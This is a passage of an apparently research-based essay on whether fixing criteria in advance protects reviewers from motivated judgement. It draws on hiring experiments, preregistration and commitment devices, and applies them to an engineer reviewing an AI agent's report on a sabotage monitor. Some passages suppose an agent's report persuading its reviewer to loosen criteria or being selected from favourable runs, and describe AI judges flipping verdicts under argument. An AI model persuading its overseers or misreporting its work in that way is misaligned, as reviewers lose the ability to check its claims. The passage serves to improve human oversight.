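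In *Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, 2010), participants tracked dots on a screen as fast as they could after hearing that speed was a sign of either high or low intelligence. They deceived themselves about their performance when the feedback came in vague words, but not when it gave precise values. Schweitzer and Hsee's *Stretching the Truth* likewise found, in four experiments on how people report private information, that people stretched the information only as far as its vagueness and uncertainty allowed.

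So writing "the evidence should be strong" before opening the report would do little to protect the engineer from persuasion. She would not have defined "strong", so she could still decide after reading that the report's evidence qualified.

### How item scores drift

Even with fixed weights, a good first impression can raise every later score. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2007), in *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option*, asked 118 students whether they would buy a handheld organiser, and described its features one at a time. All the students saw the same six features, but half saw an attractive one first (its many functions) and half an unattractive one (its price). The four neutral features scored an average of 6.06 out of 9 when the attractive feature came first and 4.86 when the unattractive one did. In the first group, 48% would have bought the organiser, compared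 with 22% in the second.

In the scoring model, a shift of half that gap across all the criteria would be enough to get the flawed report accepted. The engineer will probably read the report's confident summary first, and that is where a good impression is most likely to form. However, the students were judging how much features appealed to them, and an engineer marking evidence should have less freedom in choosing a score.

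Her opinion of one quality may also affect her marks for another. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) found that AI judges tended to give similar scores on every criterion, even when the work was objectively weaker on some. Scoring each criterion separately can reduce the problem but takes more effort. If human reviewers do the same as the AI judges, a 9 for clarity could raise the evidence score, which counts three times as much.

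Fixing what each score means might protect the item scores too. Carlson and Bond (2006), in *Improving Preference Assessment*, had 68 students choose between a cheap backpack and a comfortable one. When the page showed pictures of money, 46.7% chose the cheap one, compared with 11.1% when it showed clouds. But when students first read a list of the forms each feature could take, such as the range of padding thicknesses, only 7.1% of those who saw money chose the cheap backpack. Carlson and Bond also describe an earlier experiment by Carlson and Pearo in which reading such a list stopped people from distorting later information in favour of the option they were leaning towards.

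The groups in the backpack study were small, and choosing a backpack is a matter of taste. Still, the engineer could try something similar by writing beforehand that evidence scores 4 if the tests include only clumsy sabotage, and 6 if they also include sabotage by an agent that knows about the monitor. To get a 6, the report would then have to convince her that the extra tests were run, which is harder than convincing her that the evidence is "quite strong".

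### Predictions for the evidence to test

If fixing criteria works by limiting the search for a justification, **it should help most where the usual standards are vague**, provided the reviewer replaces them with specific ones. Where everyone already agrees on what counts as good work, there are few other criteria to choose from, so there is little to gain. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), a study of automated grading, found that turning a rubric into a locked scoring specification made an AI judge less sensitive to the rubric's wording and order. The advantage was smaller where the criteria were already concise and less ambiguous. This is only weak support, because the study varied the rubric rather than trying to persuade the judge.

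**Fixing criteria should also help more when the reviewer has a favourite.** A reviewer who doesn't care which verdict they reach has little reason to look for criteria that favour one. The hiring experiments can test this, because they compare evaluators who are likely to prefer one candidate with evaluators who are not. But a reviewer who starts out neutral may develop a preference. Russo, Meloy and Medvec (1998), in *Predecisional distortion of product information*, found that people with no prior preference between two brands soon leaned towards one, then interpreted ambiguous information in its favour. Fixed criteria could therefore give some protection even to an engineer whose team has no stake in the tool.

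**The benefit should be smallest when the argument concerns facts the reviewer can't check.** Suppose the report wrongly states that its tests included sabotage by an agent that had information about the monitor. The engineer can't tell that this is false, so she gives the evidence a 6. The total is 6.6, and she accepts a flawed report even though she followed her own instructions.

AI judges show how large this gap could be. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta challenged verdicts that nine models had already given, while keeping the question and the grading scale the same. Scripted objections repeated over ten turns changed 25% to 71% of verdicts, depending on the model. A second AI that adapted its arguments changed 62% to 91%. Where the right answer was known, most changes were for the worse. Verdicts changed most on cases where the nine models had disagreed from the start,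 and on the task of telling AI-written text from human writing, where a judge has only style to go on. The researchers chose hard cases and did not test people, so the percentages are weak evidence about the engineer. But the results suggest that persuasion may be strongest in the cases where fixed weights protect her least.

Whether reviewers want fixed criteria might also matter. In experiments, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, tested whether over 9,000 people wanted to limit their own ability to distort their beliefs. About 30% did, while more than 40% preferred to keep that freedom, even at a cost. Limits reduced self-serving behaviour only among people who had wanted them. If reviewing works the same way, a company that forces rubrics on unwilling reviewers will gain less than the scoring model implies.

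If fixing criteria helped just as much when the standards were precise and the reviewer had no favourite, that would count against this explanation. The benefit would probably come from something else, such as the extra time people spend thinking about the task. To test this, researchers could have a comparison group spend the same time writing criteria after reading the report.

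## Did fixing criteria first remove bias in hiring experiments?

Fixing criteria first removed bias in one small experiment, reported in *Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005). Uhlmann and Cohen asked people to judge applicants for jobs usually associated with one sex. In their first experiment, the job was chief of police. Some evaluators read about a streetwise applicant with little formal education, and others read about a well-educated applicant with little street experience. The applicant was a man in half of the descriptions and a woman in the rest, with the same credentials.

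Evaluators choosing a police chief rated a man and a woman with the same record as similarly tough and similarly educated, but they favoured the man when deciding which of those strengths the job needed. They gave education more weight when the man had it than when he lacked it. In the second experiment, evaluators choosing a professor of women's studies shifted the criteria in favour of the female applicant. The evaluators who were most confident in their own objectivity showed the most bias.

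In terms of the scoring model, the item scores stayed put and the weights moved. So the third experiment, with 117 people, went after the weights. Half the evaluators rated the importance of each criterion before they read about the applicant. The men's average ratings of the two applicants were:

| | Male applicant | Female applicant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without rating the criteria first | 6.06 | 4.53 | 1.53 |
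| After rating the criteria first | 5.07 | 5.31 | −0.24 |

Fixing criteria first lowered the male applicant's rating by about as much as it raised the female applicant's, and their average hardly moved (from 5.3 to 5.2). So the male raters seem to have become more even-handed, not just harsher. Two applicants with the same credentials deserve the same rating, but the experiment had no correct rating to compare with, so the raters could have given both the same wrong one.

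### Why did it work without a decision rule?

After rating the importance of the criteria, the men read about the applicant and gave an overall judgement. No formula tied that judgement to their ratings, so a man who had called education essential could still have marked down an educated woman. The early ratings must therefore have changed how the men judged, rather than binding them as a decision rule would.

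The men may have wanted to be consistent with the criteria they had just stated. In Kunda's terms, a man who has just said what a police chief needs has one fewer way to justify the verdict he wants. Rating the list may instead have made the men think about the criteria while they read, and so less about the applicant's sex. Or they may have guessed that the study was about fairness and behaved accordingly.

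The experiment can't show which of these explanations is right, and they have different consequences for the engineer. If fixing criteria worked because the men wanted to be consistent, her list will help for as long as she remembers it and would feel awkward contradicting it, which may not be long if she finds a good reason in the report to change her mind. If it worked by drawing their attention to the criteria, a colleague's list might work just as well, provided she read it shortly before the report. If the men were only behaving well for the experimenters, she should expect little benefit in her own work.

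In the job-choice study by Simon and colleagues, the students' weights moved despite their earlier ratings, which is a reason not to rely on consistency alone. But every student gave those ratings, so the study can't show whether the weights would have moved further without them.

### How far to trust 117 people

Dividing the evaluators by their own sex, the applicant's sex, and whether they had rated the criteria first gives eight groups, with about 15 people in each if the groups were equal. Averages from groups that small vary a lot by chance.

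The result also depends on the evaluator's sex. A test of the three-way interaction, meaning whether rating the criteria first changed the gap between the two applicants by different amounts for male and female evaluators, gave a p-value of .04, just under the conventional limit of .05. This dependence makes some sense, because fixing criteria should help only people who have a favourite, and in the early experiments mainly men favoured the man. But an effect that appears in only one half of a small sample often fails to replicate.

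Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the third experiment. Seventeen years after it appeared, Blair-Loy, Mayorova and colleagues (2022) knew of no other study showing that agreeing on criteria in advance reduces bias.

The first experiment's result did not hold up in a replication. In *Creative destruction in science*, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2020) combined the experiment's materials with those of a later study by Uhlmann and Cohen, recruited a much larger sample and registered their predictions beforehand. Uhlmann was a co-author. Men slightly favoured the woman for police chief, by about 0.13 standard deviations, and did so more strongly when the experimenters had made them feel objective. The applicant's sex had no overall effect on the criteria. Of 194 researchers who forecast the results, 184 had expected men to prefer the man.

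Tierney and colleagues weakened the case for the third experiment but did not refute it, because they left out the step of rating criteria first. If the original preference for men was an accident of small samples, the gap of 1.53 that the early ratings closed may have been an accident too. But attitudes may also have changed in fifteen years, or participants may have become warier of looking sexist. Greater wariness would fit the finding that people who had taken part in a similar study before tended to favour the woman. If either explanation is right, the third experiment could still be right about evaluators who have a favourite.

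In the replication, participants who thought themselves highly objective did shift their criteria, this time towards whichever qualifications the woman had, which supports that reading. Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, had already reported something similar in six studies of hiring and college admissions. Participants inflated the value of their preferred candidate's qualifications, whether they favoured their own group or another, and appeared unbiased to themselves and to others. So the evidence that people shift criteria towards a favourite is better than the evidence that rating the criteria first prevents it.

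### A later test, with scientific studies in place of applicants

The nearest thing to a second test of the remedy comes from a doctoral dissertation, *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (Ebersole, 2019), whose subject is closer to the engineer's work. Ebersole gave parents and people who expected to become parents the results of two studies on whether home care or day care is better for children. One study assigned children to a type of care at random, and the other used statistical matching, which compares children who are alike in other respects. Some participants had to say which method they considered more valid before they learned what either study had found.

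Participants who had not committed themselves tended to reject the method whose results contradicted their existing beliefs about child care. Among those who had, Ebersole found no link between those beliefs and their opinion of the evidence.

This is encouraging, since the engineer also has to decide whether a method is good enough to support a conclusion. But the bias in the experiment came from what people believed, while the engineer's problem is partly what she wants. To separate the two, Tierney and colleagues reanalysed the data using people who thought home care was better but used day care or planned to. These people's judgements followed their beliefs rather than their hopes. The commitment had no wishful thinking to remove, so the result provides little evidence about whether committing to criteria first would protect a reviewer who badly wants a report to be right.

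Participants who committed themselves also changed their beliefs more in response to the studies. Whether that is an improvement depends on the quality of the studies, because fixing criteria can stop a reviewer from acting on good instincts as well as from making bad excuses. Suppose the engineer doubts that the monitoring tool works, and writes down that a randomised comparison would convince her. She will then find it harder to dismiss a sound comparison that she dislikes, but also one that the agent ran badly, unless she wrote down what a good comparison requires.

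### Rubrics in real hiring

Many employers apply a fuller version of this idea in structured interviews, where every applicant answers the same questions and interviewers score the answers on a scale written beforehand. Research on personnel selection has generally found that structured interviews predict job performance better than free-form ones. Job performance is a better check on whether a hiring judgment was correct than any measure in the experiments above. However, structured interviews change the questions as well as the scoring, so the advantage may come from hearing comparable answers, and setting the criteria early may add little.

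Blair-Loy and colleagues studied an engineering department that used a rubric, with little or no other intervention, when hiring professors. Its members agreed on six criteria, including research productivity, research impact and teaching ability. They scored 62 shortlisted candidates from 0 (poor) to 4 (excellent) on each, then met to discuss the scores. The department hired eight men and one woman in the eight years before the rubric, and six men and three women in the four years with it.

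These hires are weak evidence. If the four women had been randomly distributed among the eighteen hires, three or more would have been hired in the rubric years about 29% of the time. Blair-Loy and colleagues also acknowledge that other things may have changed in the department over the period.

The professors scored women 0.36 points lower on research productivity than men who had published as many articles and had held their doctorates for as long. They did so even though they had all agreed that productivity mattered and articles are easy to count. Some of the gap may be legitimate, because a count ignores how good the articles are and who did most of the work on them. If the rest is bias, it entered through the item scores, which fixing the weights does not protect.

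The rubric probably didn't decide who got the jobs. Women scored higher than men on contributions to diversity, but the two groups' marks for "overall impression" did not clearly differ. A professor who disliked the result of the other five marks could offset it with the mark for overall impression, and no formula stopped the meeting from choosing someone else anyway. Of the professors who answered a survey afterwards, 78% thought the rubric may have helped them to be more objective, but the first two hiring experiments give little reason to find that reassuring.

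In *Do Rubrics Live up to Their Promise?* (2023), Culpepper, White-Lewis and colleagues observed five other search committees. The rubrics made the criteria clearer and encouraged committees to apply them, but some committees wrote or used them in ways that seemed to preserve bias. All five had a rubric, so the study can't show what they would have done without one. Culpepper and colleagues also describe research by Rivera and Tilcsik in which ratings of male and female teachers differed less on a six-point scale than on a ten-point one, so even the number of points on a scale can apparently affect who does well.

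A deeper objection is that the criteria themselves may be biased. Blair-Loy, Reynders and Cech argue in *Productivity metrics and hiring rubrics are warped by cultural schemas of merit* that scientists' shared ideas of merit distort the design of rubrics as well as the scoring. If so, a committee that fixes its criteria early may only be writing its prejudices into them. The engineer runs the same risk if everyone on her team shares a mistaken idea of what good evidence looks like.

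Other critics doubt that the bias against women exists. Ceci and Williams (2026), in *Organized Dogmatism Controls the Message about Gender Bias in the Academy*, count seven published experiments in which professors rated identical applications under a man's or a woman's name. Six found a preference for the woman, and the exception was the oldest and smallest. The blog post *REVERSAL* reports that three large replications of another famous study of sexism in science all found bias against men, whereas the original found bias against women.

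If these critics are right, a rubric that leads a department to hire more women may be adding to a bias instead of removing one. Counting the women hired can't show which is happening, because nobody knows who deserved the jobs.

### From applicants to AI reports

The engineer resembles the men in the third experiment in some ways. She hopes for a particular answer because her team wants the tool to work. The report has strengths and weaknesses, and "good evidence that a monitor works" is about as open to interpretation as "a good police chief". If the danger is that her own wishes will bias her, the hiring research gives her some reason to write down her criteria before she reads the report, but the support comes from only one small experiment and a related one about child care.

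The engineer has a harder job than the evaluators did. They had a short description and agreed about the applicant's strengths, so bias could only affect how much weight they gave each one. She has to work out how strong the evidence is from forty pages that she only partly understands. Even professors scoring something as countable as publications may have been biased.

In all of these experiments, the pressure to change the criteria came from the evaluator himself. The applicants did not argue with him, so he had to find his own reasons for deciding that education was overrated. An AI report can supply such reasons. For example, it might plausibly explain that a comparison with the existing tool means little because the two tools look for different kinds of sabotage. If the men held to their early ratings because they had no good excuse to abandon them, such an explanation could undo the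 effect of committing first. No experiment described here gave evaluators an argument for changing their criteria after they had committed to them, so the hiring research bears on motivated acceptance but hardly on persuasion.

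## What has preregistration done to researchers' flexibility?

Preregistration is a time-stamped record of a study's plan, made before anyone knows the results. Scientists adopted it for much the same reason that the engineer might fix her criteria, because a person who has already seen the data can usually find a defensible analysis that gives the answer they wanted. Preregistration is now common enough that researchers can use thousands of published results to check whether it works, whereas the hiring research had only a few small experiments.

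In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) showed how large the problem can be. Psychologists usually call a result significant if its p-value is below .05, meaning that a result at least as strong would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. A false positive is a significant result where no effect exists. Simmons and colleagues simulated thousands of experiments with no real effect, in which a researcher made some ordinary choices after seeing the data.

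| Choice left open until the data are in | False positives |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Whether to add ten more people to each group | 7.7% |
| Which of two related measures to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether and how to take sex into account | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three groups | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

The last figure is so high because the choices multiply. Under the formula given earlier for choosing among independent sets of criteria, a researcher would need about 18 separate tries, each with a 5% chance of success, to reach the same figure.

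The researchers then used the same freedom in a real experiment, and "found" that hearing the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students almost a year and a half younger. Everything in their short write-up was true, but it mentioned only 20 students and two songs. There were 34 students, some of whom heard a third song, and the researchers had looked at the results after every ten or so students before deciding whether to continue. They had also asked the students about a dozen questions, including their father's age. The p-value was .040 with an adjustment for father's age and .33 without it.

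Simmons and colleagues, citing Kunda among others, attribute such results to researchers resolving ambiguous choices in their own favour. They assume that most researchers mean to be honest. In about 30 articles, they found researchers discarding reaction times as "too fast" at cut-offs anywhere from 100 to 300 milliseconds, all of them defensible.

### Registering a study without planning the analysis

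The most detailed test of preregistration comes from economics, where registering a study and planning its analysis are separate steps. Researchers give the main American registry some basic facts about a trial and can attach a pre-analysis plan, which states in detail which hypotheses they will test and how. About half don't attach one, and nobody at the registry checks the plans.

In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) collected 15,992 test statistics from all 314 articles on randomised trials that 15 leading economics journals published from 2018 to 2021. They counted 83 of the articles as preregistered because their authors had registered before the trial's end date, and 44 of those had a pre-analysis plan.

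They looked for signs of p-hacking, which means choosing what to analyse or report according to whether it comes out significant. Their main test uses the z-statistic, which measures how large an estimate is compared with its uncertainty. A z-statistic of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of .05, the usual threshold for significance. If nobody cared about that threshold, results just above 1.96 should be no more common than results just below it. An excess just above it suggests that researchers p-hacked or that journals rejected results that fell short, but the test can't show which.

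Registration alone made no clear difference. Among the 3,870 results with z-statistics between 1.46 and 2.46, those from registered trials were 2 percentage points less likely to be statistically significant, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But among the results from registered trials, those from trials with a plan were about 10 points less likely to be significant than those from trials without one.

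Brodeur and colleagues also estimated how much more likely a significant result was to be published than a non-significant one:

| Trials | Advantage of a significant result |
|---|---|
| Not registered | 1.67 times |
| Registered, no plan | 2.09 times |
| Registered, with a plan | 1.38 times |

The natural explanation for the 10-point gap is that a plan limits researchers' flexibility and registration alone does not. But the gap may also partly reflect a problem with the trials registered without a plan, which look worse in the table than unregistered trials. When Brodeur and colleagues compared trials that had a plan with unregistered trials, they found no clear difference near the 5% threshold. They suggest, as a question for future research, that some economists may register for credibility and leave out the plan to keep their freedom.

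The result is a correlation, because economists chose whether to write plans, and those who did may have been more careful or had simpler studies. The gap also disappeared at the 10% significance threshold. The researchers' own preregistered plan did not include the comparison between trials with and without plans. They added it after suggestions from colleagues and call it exploratory. They also warn that the benefit might not survive if journals made plans compulsory, since unwilling researchers would then write them too. Based on Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's experiments, the same worry applies to forcing rubrics on reviewers.

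Some economists registered vague outcomes, such as "health outcomes", rather than specific ones, such as "incidence of cardiac arrest". Vague entries are easier to honour, and 74% of the results in articles with vague registrations concerned an outcome that the registration covered, compared with 68% in articles with specific ones. But Brodeur and colleagues found no clear sign that vague registrations went with more p-hacking at the 5% threshold. Perhaps naming the outcome precisely doesn't help much if the researcher can still choose the sample, the adjustments and the statistical model.

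There may also have been little p-hacking for even a strict plan to remove, because randomised trials in leading economics journals show less of it than other kinds of economic research do.

### Asking others to approve the plan

Registered Reports, a type of journal article, add outside review to preregistration. Researchers submit their introduction and methods before collecting data, and reviewers can demand changes. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the study whatever the result, provided the researchers do what they proposed. Reviewers then check the finished article against the plan.

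*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles, looking at the first hypothesis in each. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports.

A success rate of 96% is hard to believe, because psychologists would nearly always have to be right and run studies large enough to show it. Scheel and colleagues think less publication bias, fewer false positives, or both plausibly explain the gap. But the two groups of articles may also have tested different kinds of ideas. Researchers might save the format for hypotheses they doubt, since it guarantees publication even if the hypothesis fails.

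Ordinary preregistration has no such record. *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, a recent review by Pick, Takola and colleagues of evidence from many disciplines, calls the evidence for it mixed and the evidence for Registered Reports much clearer. The review cites only one study of ordinary preregistration on its own, which found that 69% of the results in preregistered articles were positive, compared with 68% in similar articles without preregistration. The effects were somewhat smaller in the preregistered articles (an average of 0.29 against 0.36), but not clearly so. Preregistered studies tend to have larger samples, which help them detect real effects, so a similar share of positive results could still hide a drop in false positives.

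Mellor, Corker and Whaley, who advocate preregistration, write in *Preregistration templates as a new addition to the evidence-based toxicology toolbox* that it "seems to work". But the two studies they cite for its effect on null results are the one by Scheel and colleagues, which counted results in Registered Reports, and another that did the same, according to Pick and colleagues. They also cite work that found less p-hacking in preregistered clinical trials. Brodeur and colleagues, however, mention an unpublished study by Fang and Humphreys, who found no change in the pattern of p-values near the significance thresholds after medical journals began to require registration.

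If Registered Reports work better, the fixed plan is only one possible reason. Outside reviewers also improve the plan and later check that the researchers followed it. The promise of publication removes much of the motive for p-hacking, because the researchers can now publish a null result. The engineer's rubric would not change her motive, because her team would still want the monitoring tool to work and she would still disappoint them if she reported that it didn't.

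### Success rates in large heart trials

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their primary outcome, the result by which a trial is mainly judged. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, 2 (8%) did.

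All the later trials were in the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier ones were. Registration required investigators to name their primary outcome. Before that, they could measure several outcomes and present the most successful one as the main result, and 23% of the earlier articles did not name a primary outcome at all. In 12 of the 25 later trials, a heart-related outcome other than the primary one showed a significant benefit. If the investigators had been free to present those outcomes as the main result, about half of the later trials could have reported a success, close to the earlier rate.

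Once researchers had preregistered their main outcome, they could no longer use a good result on another outcome to make up for a bad result on that one, just as evaluators can't when the weight of each criterion is fixed in advance.

However, other things besides registration also changed around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which leaves a new treatment less room to show a benefit. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations and found them weak. For example, the later trials were no more likely to compare a treatment with a rival drug instead of a placebo. But they accept that they can't show registration caused the fall.

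Another reason for caution is that 12 of the 25 later trials in their list received their first funding before 1997, the year of the law that created the registry, so the investigators can only have registered them partway through. They may still have named the primary outcome before seeing the results, but they did not do so before starting the trial.

An 8% success rate is also unusually low. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, an analysis of 120 very large trials, reports that the primary outcome significantly favoured the treatment in 33 (28%). The samples differ too much for a close comparison, but it would be a mistake to treat 8% as normal for an honest trial.

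### Trials with money at stake

None of the evidence so far separates researchers who badly want a result from those who don't. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) comes closer, because a company that tests its own drug clearly wants that drug to do well.

Sponsored drugs might look better because companies back better drugs or test them against weaker rivals, so Oostrom compared trials that tested the same drugs against each other under different funding. For instance, Wyeth funded fourteen trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, and Effexor did better in twelve. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 0.17 standard deviations more effective when its maker sponsored the trial. That is about half the average advantage of a drug over the placebo or the weakest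 drug in its trial, which was 0.35.

In 2005, a group of leading medical journals began to refuse trials that had not registered before enrolling patients. The sponsor's advantage was 0.221 standard deviations in the years up to then and about 0.07 afterwards, a drop of 0.155. The advantage also seemed to vanish among registered trials, although the evidence that they differed from unregistered ones is weaker.

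This is the closest that the evidence on preregistration comes to a test of motivated acceptance. People with a strong interest in one answer produced results that favoured it, and this tendency mostly disappeared after registration became a condition of publication. But at about the same time, a 2007 law required many trials to report their results, and attitudes to openness in medicine were shifting, so Oostrom can't say how much of the fall is due to registration.

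The way the bias arose also differs from the engineer's case. Oostrom found no sign that sponsors designed their trials to favour their own drugs. Most of the advantage arose because trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published, a pattern that was much weaker for drugs without a sponsor in the trial. Registration probably helped mainly by leaving a public record of trials that a company might have preferred to leave unpublished, which it could do without changing how anybody judged the evidence.

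Something similar could happen in AI work. A team that wants its monitoring tool approved could run the agent five times and send the engineer only the most favourable report. However carefully she wrote her rubric, it would not reveal that the report had been selected. If the company recorded every run when it started, she could ask about the other four.

### How closely researchers keep to their plans

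A plan restricts a researcher only if they follow it or admit to changing it, and often they do neither. According to Pick and colleagues, audits of preregistered studies have found changed hypotheses and undisclosed departures from the planned analysis. They suggest this may be why ordinary preregistration has shown so little effect. Mellor and colleagues, who want preregistration to spread, concede that researchers rarely do a perfect job of carrying it out or reporting it, even in clinical research, where the rules are clear.

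The available figures measure different kinds of departure:

- **Adding outcomes.** About a third of the results in the registered economics articles concerned outcomes that the registration did not mention. Eight of the 83 articles contained no registered outcome among their main results, and 40 contained nothing else.
- **Leaving things out.** Brodeur and colleagues cite a study of psychology experiments by Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, who compared published articles with the original study records. About 40% of the studies did not report all their experimental conditions, and about 70% did not report all the outcomes they had measured.
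- **Not reporting at all.** Only a quarter of registered clinical trials report results, according to Oostrom. She cites an estimate from 2020 that fewer than half of the trials covered by the 2007 law complied with it, and nobody had ever paid a fine.
- **Registering late.** From January 2018, the journals of the American Economic Association required field experiments to have a registration number. Even so, only 35% of the test statistics Brodeur and colleagues collected from those journals came from trials that had registered before they ended.

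These figures don't show that researchers were hiding something. Too many participants may drop out for the planned analysis to make sense, or a better statistical method may appear while the trial is running. An added outcome may be the most useful part of the article. But a reader who sees only the finished article can't tell a sensible change from a convenient one, and economists have no firm custom of pointing changes out.

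Comparing every article with its plan would reveal the changes, but readers rarely have the time. For a similar reason, Simmons and colleagues supported asking researchers to publish their data but thought it would do little about hidden flexibility. Readers would have to download the data and rerun the analyses to discover how much a result depended on father's age. They preferred to make authors state such things in the article. An author who wanted to hide a third group would then have to lie about it, rather than leave it out and call the omission an oversight.

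### Can a plan rescue a poor test?

A preregistered test can still be a poor one. Suppose Simmons and colleagues had registered every detail of their Beatles study, including the adjustment for father's age. Their chance of a false positive would have fallen to 5%, but any significant result would still have been false, because a song can't change anyone's date of birth. A plan can also commit researchers to a biased sample or a measure that doesn't capture what they want to study, and the registration may then make the result look more trustworthy than it is.

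Defenders of preregistration can accept all this and still argue that a plan makes a poor test easier to recognise. If researchers write down beforehand what would count against their hypothesis, readers can see whether the study had a real chance of proving it wrong. This is much harder to judge if researchers decide after seeing the results, because a hypothesis adjusted to fit the data will look as though it passed a demanding test.

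Writing the plan may also improve the study. In a survey that Pick and colleagues describe, researchers believed that preregistration strongly improved their hypotheses, designs and analysis plans, and that it made projects slightly longer and added some stress. This is only their opinion of their own work, and there is better support for having other people read the plan. Researchers who compared Registered Reports with ordinary articles rated the Registered Reports as more rigorous and of higher quality in every respect. Reviewers of a Registered Report can point out a bad measure while there is still time to replace it.

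The objection applies more strongly to the engineer, who knows less about the subject than a researcher knows about their own study and is therefore more likely to choose poor criteria. If she requires the report to test the tool on a thousand cases of sabotage, and all thousand are clumsy, she will have chosen the wrong criterion. A colleague who knows how agents hide sabotage could point this out before she opens the report, when she can still change the criterion without favouring either verdict.

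### From research plans to rubrics

The economics trials suggest that she should write down a decision rule as well as her criteria. Registrations without a plan, which resemble criteria without a decision rule, showed no benefit. "The evaluation must be realistic" would constrain her about as little as "health outcomes" constrains a researcher. A stricter entry would state the kinds of sabotage the tests must include, the lowest detection rate she would accept for each, and what she will do if the report gives a rate for only some of them. The evidence that specific wording helps by itself is weak, so she should also settle the rest of the decision in advance.

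Someone other than the evaluator should hold a copy of the rubric. Researchers who preregister on their own often drift from their plans, and the best results come from a format in which outsiders approve the plan and check the finished article against it. At the engineer's company, a colleague could compare her scores and verdict with the rubric she filed, which would take far less time than reviewing the report again.

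She should also be free to change her mind as long as she says so. Brodeur and colleagues mention a proposal by Banerjee and other economists that researchers publish a short report that sticks to the plan as far as possible, alongside a full paper that may depart from it. The engineer could similarly keep a kind of amendment log, recording the verdict under her original rubric, any different verdict she now prefers, and her reason for the change. Her manager would then see that the report failed under the original rubric and passed only after she revised the rubric.

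Preregistration also suggests that the engineer, in addition to using a rubric, could ask for the agent's analysis plan before it runs any experiments, because the agent makes the same kinds of choices as the researchers in the simulations, and makes them faster. She could then compare the report with the plan. If the plan includes testing the tool on four kinds of sabotage and the report covers three, she can ask about the fourth without understanding the statistics. She needs the plan before the work begins, because an agent could easily write a convincing one afterwards.

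Still, she has a harder task than scientists do, because the agent can argue in its report for changing a criterion, and some of its reasons will be correct. Scientists don't face arguments from their data, and the job applicants didn't make any either. A colleague who has her rubric but hasn't read the report can see that she changed a criterion after reading it, but he would have to read the agent's argument himself to know whether she was right to change it.

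## Do people and organisations keep the commitments they make to themselves?

People and organisations often break the commitments they make to themselves, and an engineer who writes a rubric for her own use is relying on a promise that nobody else enforces. Economists have studied such promises since 1955, when Robert Strotz modelled people whose preferences change predictably. Someone who foresees the change may benefit from removing some of their later options. This idea was odd in economics because a person with stable preferences can ignore an option they don't want.

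The usual example of a commitment to oneself is Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The economist Thomas Schelling described a harsher one, in which drug addicts wrote letters confessing their addiction and left them with someone who, after a relapse, would post them to the person the addicts most feared would find out.

Such arrangements are called commitment devices. The review *Commitment Contracts* distinguishes hard commitments, which carry actual penalties, from soft ones, whose only penalties are psychological. A locked account, a forfeited deposit and the addict's letter are all hard commitments, while a New Year's resolution is a soft one.

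### Choosing a penalty that is too small

People can expect a temptation and still underestimate it. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) measured this among 1,248 members of an American gym in *Who Chooses Commitment?* In their model, a visit costs effort *c* today and brings health benefits worth *b* later. A week ahead, the visit seems worthwhile if *b* is greater than *c*. On the day, people count later benefits at a fraction β of their value, so they go only if β*b* is greater than *c*.

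The researchers estimated *b* at $9.66 and β at 0.55. Members would therefore plan a visit that took $9 worth of effort, but on the day they would skip any visit that took more than $5.31. They partly foresaw this, expecting to behave as if β were 0.84.

Suppose a member plans a visit that will cost her $9 and agrees to pay a fine immediately if she stays at home. She expects to value the visit at $8.11 when the day comes, so a $1 fine looks large enough. But she will actually value it at only $5.31, and it would take a fine of at least $3.69 to get her to go. With the $1 fine, she stays at home and pays, which leaves her worse off than if she had promised nothing.

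### Locked savings and forfeited deposits

The best-known field experiment is Ashraf, Karlan and Yin's *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006). A rural bank in the Philippines offered 710 clients an account that locked their savings until a date or balance they had chosen. The account paid ordinary interest, so the lock was its main attraction, and 202 clients (28%) opened one. After a year, the savings of all 710 clients had grown by an average of 411 pesos (about $8) more than those of a control group, a difference equal to roughly 80% of their initial savings.

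The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The difference was only just significant at the 10% level, the loosest in common use. The bank also visited a third group to encourage saving in ordinary accounts, and the clients offered a locked account did not clearly save more than this group. Half the locked accounts never received a second deposit, and only 6 of the 62 clients who chose a target balance reached it within the year.

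Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) worked with the same bank on a harder commitment. The bank offered 781 smokers a contract to pay money into an account for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine. If they failed, the bank would give their money to charity. Of the 781, 83 (11%) signed. Six months after the contracts ended, the bank gave study participants a surprise test with nothing at stake. Those who had been offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, an increase of about a third.

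The contract itself probably explains only part of this. In the largest wave of the study, 13.7% of the control group passed the surprise test, compared with 23.7% of the smokers who signed a contract and 18.1% of those who turned it down. Too few smokers signed to account for the whole difference between those offered a contract and the control group. The offer may have prompted some people to try quitting without a contract, or chance may have contributed. Among the signers, 66% failed the six-month test and lost their deposits.

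### The deadline experiment

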